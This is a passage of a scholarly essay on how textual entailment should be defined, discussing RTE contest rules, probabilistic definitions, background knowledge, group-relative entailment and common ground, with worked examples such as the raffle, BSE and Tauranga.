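So the word "justified" adds inferences that readers overlook and removes inferences that they shouldn't make. But it also means the definition is no longer operational in the sense that the RTE organizers intended. Annotators can easily report what they infer, but even a unanimous vote is only evidence of whether the inference is justified.

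### Inferring without believing

After a fourth repair, which concerns probability and comes up below, the definition is that T textually entails H if a typical reader of T would be justified in inferring the proposition that H expresses from the proposition that T expresses. (Korman and colleagues add that what is typical depends on the group of readers.)

Inferring a claim is different from coming to believe it. From "The moon is made of green cheese" anyone may infer that the moon is made of cheese, though nobody will believe either statement. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician likewise assumes something false and draws conclusions from it until one is plainly absurd. In another example, a pacifist who believes that killing is always wrong correctly infers that killing a life-threatening tapeworm would be wrong, finds this absurd and gives up the principle. If entailment were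 defined by what readers would be justified in *believing* on the basis of T, neither the moon sentence nor the pacifist's principle would entail its conclusion.

This matters for unreliable sources. Korman and colleagues imagine a deposition transcript in which a witness says he and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30 pm on April 2, 2015, and later says they were at a gym at that same time. A reader shouldn't believe the first statement on this evidence, but the transcript still entails it, and a program that extracts the witness's statements should return it.

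The distinction also helps with texts that conflict with background knowledge. A reader who merely supposes that the moon is made of cheese temporarily sets aside the part of K that conflicts with this. This is belief contraction again, but people do it so easily that they hardly notice.

### Does "from the text" replace the background-alone condition?

Korman and colleagues set no condition on what the background knowledge K entails without the text T. They may not need one, because if a reader has to infer the hypothesis H from T, a claim the reader already knows shouldn't pass. We can test this with the claim that Paris is in France.

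Suppose the text is "There are Algerians in Paris" and the claim is "Paris is in France". The background knowledge K entails the claim by itself, so the pair fails the background-alone condition. It also fails the definition of Korman and colleagues, because the presence of Algerians in Paris is no reason to think that Paris is in France. As in the case about lions, the reader has good grounds for the claim, but those grounds have nothing to do with what the text states.

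Now let the text be "Paris, the capital of France, expects rain". Taken literally, the background-alone condition rejects this pair too, because everybody already knows the claim. The pair passes under the definition of Korman and colleagues, because readers can infer something they already believe, just as they can infer something they don't believe. This is the better result, and it doesn't require working out what K would be like without the claim.

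So far, "from the text" does better than the condition it might replace, but Korman and colleagues don't define "from". The fact that Paris is in France helps a reader infer from the Algerians in Paris that there are Algerians in France. If K may help, why can't a reader start from the Algerians in Paris, add that Paris is in France, and conclude that Paris is in France? The obvious answer is that this inference doesn't use T. Korman and colleagues consider a definition on which a deduction must use all its premises, but they reject it because deep theorems would satisfy it. Yet "from" seems to require something similar.

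Once we spell this out, some of the problems with the formal rule return. The inference to "There are Algerians in Paris, which is in France" depends on T, so such claims still have to be split. The definition also allows the insider's conclusion about the bankruptcy, since the insider is surely justified in inferring it from the notice of the Sunday meeting. At most, we can say that a typical reader would not be justified in inferring it.

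### Long chains

Strict entailment is transitive: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment is not. Their example is a proof of 100 steps. Each step textually entails the next because the next follows trivially from it, but the axioms do not textually entail the theorem. They imagine a person who asks a search engine whether every whole number above 1 that isn't prime is a product of primes in exactly one way. A page listing the axioms of set theory would be of no use to that person.

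Korman and colleagues argue that the existence of a proof doesn't justify typical readers of the axioms in inferring the theorem, because those readers don't have the proof. A justification can exist without a particular person having it. For example, if every news channel has reported that a court found Smith guilty, there is a justification for believing it, but someone who hasn't seen the news doesn't have that justification.

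Other researchers have relied on transitivity. Jonathan Berant, Ido Dagan and Jacob Goldberger used it in 2012 to learn entailment rules, by requiring a program that accepts "A entails B" and "B entails C" to accept "A entails C" as well. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared three ways of defining the usual labels in formal logic and showed that entailment is transitive under all three. It also gave some experimental support for transitivity by testing a classifier trained mostly on photo captions paired with claims people had written about them. The researchers took 2,975 cases in which the classifier had correctly found that a caption entails one claim and that this claim entails another. In 96.8 percent of them, it also labeled the caption as entailing the second claim.

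These results are consistent with the example of the proof, because Blanck and colleagues tested two-step chains of claims about everyday scenes. A reader can easily keep two steps in mind but not a hundred, and there is no sharp cutoff in between. Programs can therefore reasonably treat entailment as transitive over short chains, provided that every step is certain.

### Added sentences

Strict entailment is also monotonic, which means that adding sentences to a text never removes anything that the text entailed. Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment lacks this property too. In the picture book *The Giving Tree*, a boy cuts down a tree to make a boat, and the narrator reports that the tree was happy. The text entails that the tree was happy until the next sentence, "But not really", is added. Their other example is "Bill is so responsible", which supports the claim that Bill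 is responsible when read alone, but not when it follows a sentence saying that Bill has once again forgotten to set his alarm and missed the start of a meeting.

The example about Bill is weaker than it looks. On their own account, the sarcastic sentence expresses the proposition that Bill is irresponsible, and inferences start from propositions. The longer text therefore replaces the shorter text's proposition with another rather than adding one to it, so even a strictly logical relation would give a different result.

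Any inference that goes beyond strict entailment can fail when more information comes in. For example, "Some students managed to pass the exam" supports the claim that some students did not pass. If the text continues "In fact, all of them did", the first sentence is still literally true, but the claim no longer follows. Finding one supporting sentence is therefore not enough for a checker, because another sentence in the source may cancel the support.

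### The cardinal and the raffle

Under the 2005 guidelines, which PASCAL printed with the definition, annotators should accept inferences that are very probable, even if they are not completely certain. In the guidelines' example, a news report mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 "that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo and six others", and the claim is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory, he could have died of his wounds months later, in 1994, but the organizers labeled the claim as true because the context implies that he died in 1993. The guidelines of a later contest, which Poliak reprints, keep the rule almost word for word.

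Korman and colleagues made their fourth repair because of a case that seems to call for the opposite verdict:

(T) John entered a million-ticket raffle.

(H) John lost the raffle.

If John has one ticket and every ticket has the same chance, the probability of H is 0.999999. But T leaves open who won, and we would not say that it entails H. Korman and colleagues conclude that the reader must be justified in inferring H itself, not just that H is very probable, so they removed "most probably" from the definition.

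The two sides can't differ only in how probable they require a claim to be, because the raffle is the more probable of the two cases. Suppose that for one in every 10,000 news reports of a killing in May, the victim died in the following year. The claim about the cardinal then has a probability of 0.9999, which is lower than the probability that John lost. The claim that John lost therefore meets any probability threshold that the claim about the cardinal meets.

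A defender of the 2005 rule could accept this and say that T does entail that John lost, since anyone who had to bet would bet on it. This reply runs into the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose the text lists all million ticket holders, with one ticket each, and states that one of them won. Each person on the list very probably lost, so a summary with a million sentences of the form "So-and-so lost" would pass a check of each sentence, even though the source strictly entails that the summary as a whole is false. A defender of the rule can escape the paradox by denying that a text must entail "A and B" whenever it entails A and entails B. But procedures that split a sentence into claims, and accept the sentence if the source entails each claim, depend on that principle.

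The defender can also say that the rule was never meant for raffles. The organizers told annotators to avoid vague examples, where the inference might be right but isn't clearly very probable. They later discarded the roughly 20 percent of pairs on which two judges disagreed and about another 13 percent that looked controversial. The remaining pairs were mostly ordinary news on which people agree, and the rule did little harm there.

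Korman and colleagues need to explain why the cardinal's death in 1993 follows when John's loss doesn't. They don't discuss the cardinal, but the philosopher Martin Smith has proposed an account of justification that would help them. According to Smith, evidence justifies a belief if it would take some special explanation for the evidence to be true and the belief false. If the cardinal had survived until 1994, we would want to know why the report attributes his death to the shootout without mentioning the months in between. John's winning the raffle would need no such explanation, since some ticket had to win.

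The account seems to fit another example from the 2005 proceedings, by Oren Glickman, Ido Dagan and Moshe Koppel. The text is that Harry is returning to his Iowa hometown to get married, and the claim is that Harry was born in Iowa. They would not accept that the text settles the claim, because Harry might have moved there as a child, which would be ordinary and need no special explanation. People can disagree about what needs explaining, so the account doesn't give annotators a sharp rule.

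Moving the probability into the claim keeps what is right about both views. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" supports "John almost certainly lost". A reader is justified in inferring this outright, and the inference remains correct even if John turns out to have won. A summary that leaves out "almost certainly" makes a stronger claim than the source supports.

### Entailment as a rise in probability

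The researchers who wrote the standard definition also tried to state the relation in terms of probability. Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, give the fullest version. They imagine a source that produces texts, and every text comes with a hidden possible world, which fixes whether each claim is true or false. P(H) is the probability that H is true in the world that comes with a text, before we know which text it is. P(H | T) is the probability that H is true once we know that the source has produced T. Then T probabilistically entails H if

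P(H | T) > P(H),

so T entails H if it makes H more likely than it was before. If the condition holds, P(H | T) also serves as a measure of confidence in H.

This definition takes as evidence the fact that someone produced the text, and Glickman and Dagan explain why this can support different conclusions than the truth of the text does. Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there themselves. But writers seldom mention where a person's father was born unless the person was born somewhere else, so the sentence "His father was born in Italy" may well make it less likely that the son was born in Italy. This is a sensible account of what readers can learn from a text, but it makes "All your base are belong to us" a problem again. The fact that someone wrote this sentence certainly raises the probability that its author isn't a native speaker, so under the probabilistic definition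 the sentence entails that its author isn't a native speaker.

The definition requires only that the claim's probability rise, by any amount and to any level. The table shows three rises and two ways of measuring their size. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

| P(H) | P(H given T) | Ratio of the two | Factor by which the odds grow |
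|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 300 | 428 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 1.05 | 53 |

For the first row, suppose that 95 percent of adults in a country own a mobile phone, and that 96 percent of adults with jobs do. A text that mentions the job of an adult named Ben then entails that Ben owns a phone, although he was almost as likely to own one before we knew he had a job. For the second row, suppose again that one person in 1,000 has a disease, but that the test is better than the one Ms. Jones took and comes out positive for only 23 healthy people in 10,000. A report of a positive test then raises the probability of disease from 0.001 to about 0.3, which is a large increase, but the person still probably doesn't have the disease.

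Glickman and Dagan deal with the second kind of case by adding that applications would typically require P(H | T) to be high. A threshold of 0.9 excludes the disease but not the phone. To exclude the phone, we also have to require that the text make a real difference to the probability. The odds measure this difference better than the ratio of the two probabilities does. A rise from 0.95 to 0.999 removes 98 percent of the remaining doubt, but the ratio is only 1.05, because a probability of 0.95 can't grow by much more than that. If we require a probability of at least 0.9 and at least a tenfold increase in the odds, the third row passes and the first two don't.

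But the raffle passes both tests. Before we read the text, it is very unlikely that John lost this raffle, because most people didn't enter it. The text raises the probability from almost zero to 0.999999. So choosing better numbers can't solve the problem that Korman and colleagues found.

What happens to a claim that is already certain? If P(H) = 1, then "H and T" is exactly as probable as T, and

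P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(T) / P(T) = 1

for every text that has some chance of occurring. No text can raise the probability of H, so no text entails it. This is the counterpart of the background-alone condition, and it would cause the same trouble with texts that state well-known facts. Glickman and Dagan avoid the trouble by reserving a probability of 1 for tautologies, meaning claims that are true by logic alone. Even "Paris is the capital of France" may start below 1 in their model, and it may be false in the world that comes with a text on some other subject. A text that calls Paris the capital of France can then raise the probability and entail the claim.

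A text can raise the probability of a claim without stating it. If we start out unsure whether Paris is the capital of France, a report that the French president flew back to Paris after a summit makes this more likely. Under the probabilistic definition, the report entails the claim, though most people would call it a hint at best.

### Where the numbers come from

Glickman and his colleagues needed actual numbers for their entry in the first RTE challenge, and they took them from a web search engine. For each word u in the claim, their program looked for the word v in the text that best predicted it. If n(v) is the number of web pages that contain v, and n(u, v) is the number that contain both words, the estimate was

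P(H | T) ≈ the product, over all words u in H, of the largest n(u, v) / n(v) for any word v in T.

The program labeled a claim "entailed" if the result was above 0.005, the threshold that had worked best on the development data. Ten words with a factor of 0.6 each give a product of 0.006, which is above the threshold, although a claim with a probability of 0.006 is not well supported. The estimate therefore had little to do with how likely the claim was to be true. The program was right on 59 percent of the test pairs, among the best results in the contest.

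In a companion study, *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005) applied the definition directly. Their program labelled a pair as entailed whenever it estimated P(H | T) to be higher than P(H). They told two judges to accept a pair if they could infer the claim "with high confidence", which is a much stricter standard than a rise in probability. The program and the judges still agreed on 70 percent of the pairs. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, which Glickman and colleagues attribute partly to the probabilistic nature of the task.

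More recent work suggests that readers don't share an estimate of how likely a claim is, at least when it is neither very likely nor very unlikely. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for 210 pairs such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated each pair from 0 to 100. They agreed fairly well on claims that most of them found very likely or very unlikely, and less well on claims in between. They never closely agreed that a claim was about as likely as not. When new groups of people rated 30 of the pairs, the average ratings hardly changed, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

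This is good news for the RTE organizers, who had tried to keep only clear cases. It also limits what a threshold can do, because people who agree that a claim is very likely may not be able to tell 0.95 from 0.999, and that difference can determine whether a text has contributed anything.

Kamath and colleagues asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to rate each pair 30 times. The models rarely rated a pair near the middle of the scale, and their 30 answers almost always varied less than the human raters' answers. Because a model can look certain about a pair on which people are divided, its ratings don't settle the matter either.

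Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, point out that models which state probabilities tend to repeat a few common values, such as 10 or 75 percent. To avoid this, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and trained models to give each interval a probability. The estimate is the average of the intervals' values, weighted by these probabilities, so it can fall anywhere on the scale. The method estimates P(H | T). Measuring what the text has contributed also requires an estimate of P(H).

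It is also somewhat unclear what such a number measures. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes models that return "the probability that the premise P entails the hypothesis H". In its example, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk while the sun is setting, and the claim that she is going for an evening run gets a score of 0.85. This could mean that the claim has an 85 percent chance of being true, or that the text has an 85 percent chance of entailing it. The two readings are hard to tell apart in this example but easy to tell apart in the raffle example, where John almost certainly lost and the text almost certainly doesn't entail that he did.

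### How a chain of probable steps decays

If likely inferences count as entailments, even short chains of them can fail. Suppose a reader infers H₁ from T, H₂ from H₁, and so on, and each step has a probability of 0.95 given the text and all the earlier steps. The probability that all n steps hold is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for two steps, 0.77 for five and 0.60 for ten. At fourteen steps it is 0.49, so the chain is more likely than not to contain an error. The last claim may still be true for some other reason, so its own probability can be higher. If a claim needs a probability of 0.95 to count as entailed, one step meets the threshold, but two may not. At 0.99 per step, the product stays above 0.95 for up to five steps.

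This calculation is fairly optimistic, because it assumes that each step takes the whole text into account. Suppose a source reports that Anna is an intern at a bank. It follows with certainty that she works at a bank. If 95 percent of the people who work at banks have permanent contracts, she very likely has one, given only that she works at a bank. But interns normally don't have permanent contracts, so the probability falls from 1 to almost 0 in one step, although each step looks fine by itself.

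The same thing can happen when a source is too long and a checker compares the claim with a summary instead. If the summary mentions only that Anna works at a bank, the claim about her contract looks well supported, because the summary omits the word in the source that rules the claim out.

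## Which knowledge counts as background, and whose

If the notice of the Sunday board meeting doesn't support the insider's claim about bankruptcy, then K must exclude the insider's rule about Sundays. Dagan and his colleagues never listed what common background knowledge includes, and three linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) complained about this omission in the year of the first contest.

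Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, approved of testing whether programs understand language but wanted the organizers of such tests to be more precise about what a program should have to know. They proposed sorting inferences by what commits the writer of a text to a claim. This gave three fairly clear kinds of inference and a remainder, world knowledge, which they found much harder to define.

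### What commits a writer to a claim

Linguists use "entailment" more narrowly, for a claim that follows from what the writer asserts because of what the words mean. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night. Replacing a word with a more general one often gives an entailment, so "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John". Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but not the other way around. "All" has a similar effect on the noun after it. "All companies have to file annual reports" entails "All Fortune 500 companies have to file annual reports", although this claim is longer and more specific than the text. A program that only checks whether the text contains everything in the claim will get such pairs wrong.

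Conventional implicatures are commitments a writer makes by using a particular word or construction, without asserting them. Both "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commit the writer to the claim that Bush was right. Many linguists call this presupposition, but Zaenen and colleagues avoid that term because people tend to confuse it with old information, and conventional implicatures often tell readers something new. A news report on the spy Robert Hanssen says that "Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty. The writer uses the relative clause to inform readers who have never heard of Hanssen, without presenting the spying as news. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the writer to Ames's success, but the similar sentence "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

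Conversational implicatures, such as the earlier inferences about the exam and the crash, depend on the assumption that cooperative writers say as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, but the writer can add "In fact we fear that all of them are dead" without contradiction. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that I read it, unless I add that I played tennis instead. Zaenen and colleagues accept these inferences when the task supplies only one sentence and that sentence doesn't cancel them. They exclude implicatures that require more context, such as those of a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting.

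For all three kinds, the reader assumes that the writer is trustworthy, but not that the people quoted are. One RTE text reports a statement, supposedly from al Qaida, in which the group claimed to have kidnapped an American in Riyadh. The organizers labeled it true that a U.S. citizen had been kidnapped there. Zaenen and colleagues object that the writer hasn't vouched for the kidnapping, and that the word "claimed" may even express doubt.

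Zaenen and colleagues don't try to exclude world knowledge completely, since nobody could follow a news story without knowing that Tuesday comes after Monday. They also accept facts that are "commonly available and static", such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They ask for a more explicit definition of these facts but don't supply one. Both terms need defining, because what is available varies from person to person, and few facts about countries and governments stay the same for long.

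### Mad cows and Nirvana

Their best evidence that the organizers needed a definition is a comparison of two pairs from the development data. In the first, the text says that a farmer who was in contact with cows "suffering from BSE – the so-called mad cow disease" has died. The claim, labeled "true", is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. The text doesn't spell out BSE, which can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. To choose the right expansion, a reader has to know that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease.

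In the second pair, the text describes "Nirvana leader Kurt Cobain" as giving meaning to "his 'Teen Spirit' coda". The claim is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the label is "false". Apparently annotators could assume that readers know what BSE stands for, but not that they know the full title of a famous 1990s rock song.

The background-alone condition, which NIST adopted only later, gives no reason to label the two pairs differently. Almost anyone who recognizes "Teen Spirit" as a short title already knows whose song it is, so K alone entails the claim, which would support the second label. But many people who could spell out BSE in 2005 also already knew that it was mad cow disease. And in both cases we can imagine a reader who knows only what the short form stands for and learns the rest from the text.

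### Manning's defense of ordinary judgment

Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the organizers were right to rely on ordinary readers. In the talk abstract *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) describes the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common-sense knowledge that takes. In a paper from the same year, he also asked for judges who are awake and informed but not professional semanticists. On this view, people can recognize textual inference even though it may be hard to define.

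His examples show why he cared more about useful conclusions than about classifying them. In one, a customer writes to a company that a Squeezebox, a music player, "regularly skips during music playback". The company would like its program to conclude that the customer has set up the device and can hear music through it. In another, a text says that Jorma Ollila joined Nokia in 1985 and held management positions "before taking the helm in 1992", and the program should conclude that he has served as chief executive. It is hard to say whether this takes knowledge of English or of companies, because a reader has to know both what the idiom means and that the person at the helm of a company is normally its chief executive. An annotator can accept the conclusion without deciding which kind of knowledge it requires.

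Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* (2006) that one can mark off the different kinds of inference and still keep all of them in the test. They had already written in 2005 that it seemed "pointless" to exclude facts like the location of Baghdad. Despite the 2006 title, they had wanted to remove some pairs in the earlier paper, but mostly because these pairs tested spelling or had labels that the linguists considered wrong. They mainly wanted to add pairs, including made-up ones, that would test particular kinds of inference.

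A program can draw such lines without being rigid, as the PARC group's program for the 2007 contest shows. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes how the program translated the text and the claim into a formal representation of their meaning, then looked for entailment or contradiction. The group entered one version with a strict test and another with a looser one.

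Manning seems right that ordinary readers can provide the labels, and asking for a theory of implicature first would slow everyone down. But a label doesn't show what the annotator assumed. If the annotators had written "BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy" next to the first pair, someone would probably have noticed the inconsistency with the second. A record of assumptions matters more to someone relying on a source to support a claim than it does in a contest, because the assumed fact may be the part that is wrong.

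### Twenty kinds of common-sense knowledge

In *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Peter LoBue and Alexander Yates (2011) started with 600 pairs from the 2009 contest. They dropped pairs labeled "unknown" and pairs that a reader could decide mostly from knowledge of language, such as synonyms or what a pronoun refers to. For each of the remaining 108 pairs, one of them wrote out the steps that lead from the text to the label. The work took more than three months in all.

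One text is about Nadya Suleman, who gave birth to octuplets and has four of them at home "along with her six other children". The claim is that she has 14 children. The written-out inference adds two facts, that octuplets are eight children and that eight plus six is 14.

The 108 inferences contained 221 statements of world knowledge, for which LoBue and Yates devised 20 categories. Five undergraduates with no training in language processing assigned the statements to categories. The table gives eight of the categories. Agreement is measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

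| Category | Example | Share of statements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia. | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Functionality | A person can have only one father. | 8.7% | 0.66 |
| Definitions | A "seat" holds one person. | 7.8% | 0.63 |
| Preconditions | A naturalized citizen of a place was not born there. | 7.1% | 0.78 |
| Support and opposition | Whoever founds something supports it. | 6.6% | 0.68 |
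| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people. | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter linked to a painting most likely painted it. | 3.8% | 0.15 |
| Cultural or situational | A half-hour drive is "near". | 2.1% | 0.27 |

Overall agreement was 0.678, and the categories covered 97 percent of the statements. So most of the knowledge that readers add can be sorted into categories, though the dispute of 2005 might suggest otherwise. But much of it was missing from the databases researchers were then building. Familiar kinds of entries, such as places, causes and the parts of things, made up only about 40 percent of it. LoBue and Yates point out that a different person might have reached the same labels through different steps and facts.

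One category, called omniscience, is more an assumption that the text is complete than knowledge of the world. In one example, a text reports that Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the organizers labeled the claim that he is accused of robbery as a contradiction. This label is right only if the text mentions all the charges. The reader relies on what Zaenen and colleagues call a conversational implicature, because a cooperative reporter who knew of a robbery charge would have mentioned it. That assumption is risky when the source is short, and "unknown" would be a safer label.

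LoBue and Yates describe their facts as usually rather than universally true, and how often a fact holds can depend on where the reader lives. Nearly everyone born in the United States is a citizen from birth, so naturalized citizens were almost always born abroad. In Germany, many people born to foreign parents have become citizens by naturalization. An American annotator may therefore find it obvious that a naturalized German was born outside Germany, while a German annotator would not. Similarly, a half-hour drive may be near in rural Australia and far in the Netherlands. About a fifth of all the statements concerned places, well-known people and organizations, or the customs of a culture, and readers from different countries are most likely to differ on these.

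### Removing knowledge from programs

If readers need so much background, programs should do worse without it. The organizers of the later contests tested this with ablation: removing one component of a program, rerunning it and comparing the scores. Bentivogli and colleagues report that ten of the thirteen teams in the main task of 2011 submitted ablation tests. Of the 21 tests that met the requirements, 16 removed a source of knowledge and five removed a tool, such as one that recognizes names.

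The teams most often removed WordNet, an electronic dictionary that records, for example, that murdering is a kind of killing. Programs usually did slightly worse without it, though some did slightly better. One program, however, lost 9.81 points, about a third of its score of 29.81 out of 100. The effect of removing Wikipedia also varied widely between programs.

Background knowledge may matter more than these results suggest. A program benefits from a fact only if it finds the fact when it's needed and combines it correctly with the text, and the best program in 2011 scored only 48 out of 100. Removing one resource at a time also hides the value of overlapping resources, because another may still supply the missing fact. WordNet mostly contains relations between words, and LoBue and Yates had set aside pairs that such relations could settle. The organizers warn that teams used the same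 resource in different ways, so the tests don't measure its general value.

### Entailment for a group of readers

Neither the 20 categories nor the ablation tests settle whose knowledge counts. Zaenen and colleagues had already run into this problem. In one RTE pair, the text says that hippos often come into conflict with people, and the claim is that hippos attack people. Zaenen and colleagues reject the pair but admit that the inference might be reasonable for someone who knows a lot about hippos. In another pair, women sue Wal-Mart for keeping them out of management jobs "because they were women", and the claim is that they sued for sexual discrimination. Zaenen and colleagues think this inference takes specialized legal knowledge, but many ordinary readers would probably make it at once.

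Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group. T entails H relative to a group G if a typical member of G who reads T would be justified in inferring H from it. They give two examples:

(T) Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green.

(H) FeSO₄·7H₂O is green.

(T) Phil Rudd is from Tauranga.

(H) Phil Rudd is from New Zealand.

Chemists know that the name and the formula stand for the same compound, and New Zealanders know that Tauranga is one of their larger cities. Most other people know neither fact. A search program for chemists should therefore return the first text when someone asks about the formula, and the *New Zealand Herald* would want its search program to return the second text when someone asks whether Rudd is from New Zealand. The texts wouldn't answer these questions for users without the relevant knowledge, so Korman and colleagues count each pair as an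 entailment only for the group that has it.

This explains why our judgments about such pairs waver, but it doesn't settle who chooses the group. For a search program the answer is fairly easy, since its developers usually know who will use it. When someone cites a source in an argument, the choice is open to abuse. Relative to company insiders, the notice of the Sunday meeting entails that the company is about to file for bankruptcy. With a small enough group of well-informed people, almost any text would entail almost any truth. The proposal therefore doesn't rule out the insider's inference, but it does show that "the notice supports the claim" is incomplete unless it specifies for which readers. To prevent abuse, one would have to choose the group before looking at the pair.

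Defining background knowledge by group is also difficult when an inference needs facts that different groups know. Suppose a text reports that a factory in Tauranga sells ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, and the claim is that a factory in New Zealand sells FeSO₄·7H₂O. The text entails the claim only for a group such as New Zealand chemists, because typical chemists don't know where Tauranga is and typical New Zealanders don't know the formula. Each further bridging fact may require a still narrower group.

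The example of the chemists also conflicts with the background-alone condition. Chemists typically know both the formula and that the compound is green (an old name for it is "green vitriol"). For them, K alone entails the claim, so the pair fails under NIST's rule. For most other people, the pair fails because K and T together don't entail the claim. The rule accepts the pair only for the unusual group who know the formula but not the color. Korman and colleagues' definition avoids this result because it has no background-alone condition.

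One could instead specify the knowledge directly. Korman and colleagues mention a theorem prover that Johan Bos and Katja Markert built in 2005, which took its geographical facts from the CIA World Factbook. A checker for chemistry could have a table of names and formulas but no table of colors. K would then be a list that anyone can inspect, and the pair about ferrous sulfate would pass both conditions. Such a list can't include everything that readers use. For example, one inference in LoBue and Yates's data required the fact that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor racing teams, which fit none of the 20 categories. But for a narrow subject, it is easier to agree on a list than on what a typical reader knows.

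Another difficulty arises when the person who receives an answer isn't in the group. Suppose a user in Canada asks a program where Phil Rudd is from. The program answers "New Zealand" and cites a sentence that mentions only Tauranga. A New Zealander who checks the citation will accept it, but the user can't see why the sentence supports the answer. Korman and colleagues would say there is no entailment relative to this user. Yet the answer may be what the user needs, because the program has supplied a fact the user lacked.

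The practical solution is to state the bridging fact and cite a source for it. The program could answer that Rudd is from Tauranga, a city in New Zealand, and cite both the original sentence and an atlas. This moves the bridging fact from K to T, so the user no longer has to belong to a group that already knows it. It also prevents the odd result from earlier, where a sentence fails because it states a bridging fact that isn't in the source.

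### Common ground

In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker counts something as common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Two people can therefore both know a fact without it being common ground. If each of us knows about a surprise party but thinks the other doesn't, the party isn't common ground, and neither of us can rely on it when speaking.

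Stalnaker represents common ground as a set of possible worlds, C, which contains every way things could be that is compatible with what the participants take for granted. When they accept an assertion, they drop the worlds in which it is false. If we write T and H for the sets of worlds in which the text and the claim are true, the two conditions of the RTE rule become

C ∩ T ⊆ H (the claim holds in every world that remains after the text)

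C ⊈ H (it didn't already hold in all of them before).

This is the same rule as before, except that K is now what the writer and readers jointly take for granted. The change helps with the insider, because the company publishes its notice for people who mostly know nothing about Sunday meetings, and it doesn't expect them to infer a bankruptcy. The insider's rule is not common ground, so the notice doesn't support the claim. If the chairman sends the same notice to directors who all know the rule, and know that the others know it, they are right to read it as an announcement of bankruptcy. The laboratory report on the diabetic patient is similar to the second case, because laboratories write for doctors and both take the diagnostic threshold for granted.

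Common ground also partly answers the question of who picks the group, since writers pick it when they decide what to explain. In a 1981 paper, Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall pointed out that people who have never met can have common ground because each knows which communities the other belongs to. A reporter for the *New Zealand Herald* can write "Tauranga" without explanation, while a reporter in London would probably add "in New Zealand". A checker can look for signs like these in the source, such as the relative clause about Hanssen. A newspaper that includes that clause doesn't expect every reader to know who he was.

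But the common-ground standard is too strict when people use a text as evidence rather than as a message. Suppose a diary from 1850 describes a child's constant thirst, rapid weight loss and fruity-smelling breath. A doctor today could infer that the child probably had diabetes, using medical knowledge that the diarist didn't have. The diary supports that claim, and historians often rely on such inferences. Common ground is therefore the right standard for deciding what a writer told readers, but what a group can learn from a text depends on that group's own background knowledge. A summary that begins "According to the diary, the child had diabetes" would wrongly present the doctor's inference as something the diarist wrote.

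An answer that cites a source involves two conversations, one between the source's writer and its original readers, and one between the program and its user. A fact can be common ground in the first but unknown to the user in the second, as Tauranga's location is to the Canadian user. The program and its user may also share knowledge that the original readers lacked, especially when the source is old.

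### Background that changes

One of LoBue and Yates's examples of a well-known fact is that Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy. This was true when they published their paper in June 2011, but he resigned that November. If a text from 2009 reports a remark by "the Italian prime minister", the claim that Berlusconi made the remark still follows, but only for a reader who uses background knowledge from 2009.

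For RTE, Bentivogli and colleagues tie the text and claim to the publication dates of their source documents, and annotators have to interpret verb tenses accordingly. The date can also determine whom a sentence is about. In an example from Manning's 2006 abstract, Romano Prodi met "the US President George Bush" last week, and a reader needs to know roughly when this was to tell whether Bush is the father or the son.

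In another task of the 2011 contest, programs checked facts that other programs had extracted for a database. The database had no place for dates, so the organizers had to ignore time. In one text, Chris Simcox "lived in Tucson, Ariz., before relocating to Phoenix". The organizers counted this as entailing that he lives in Tucson, which would mislead a reader who wants to know where he lives.

Even geographical facts can change. Juba was in Sudan until July 2011, when South Sudan became independent with Juba as its capital. A 2010 report about a doctor working in Juba therefore supports the claim that the doctor worked in Sudan, while a similar report from 2012 supports the claim that the doctor worked in South Sudan. Given what we know now, the 2010 report also supports the claim that the doctor worked in what is now South Sudan. This use of later knowledge is harmless because it only redescribes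 the place, whereas the hindsight in the Pamuk case could have changed the label.

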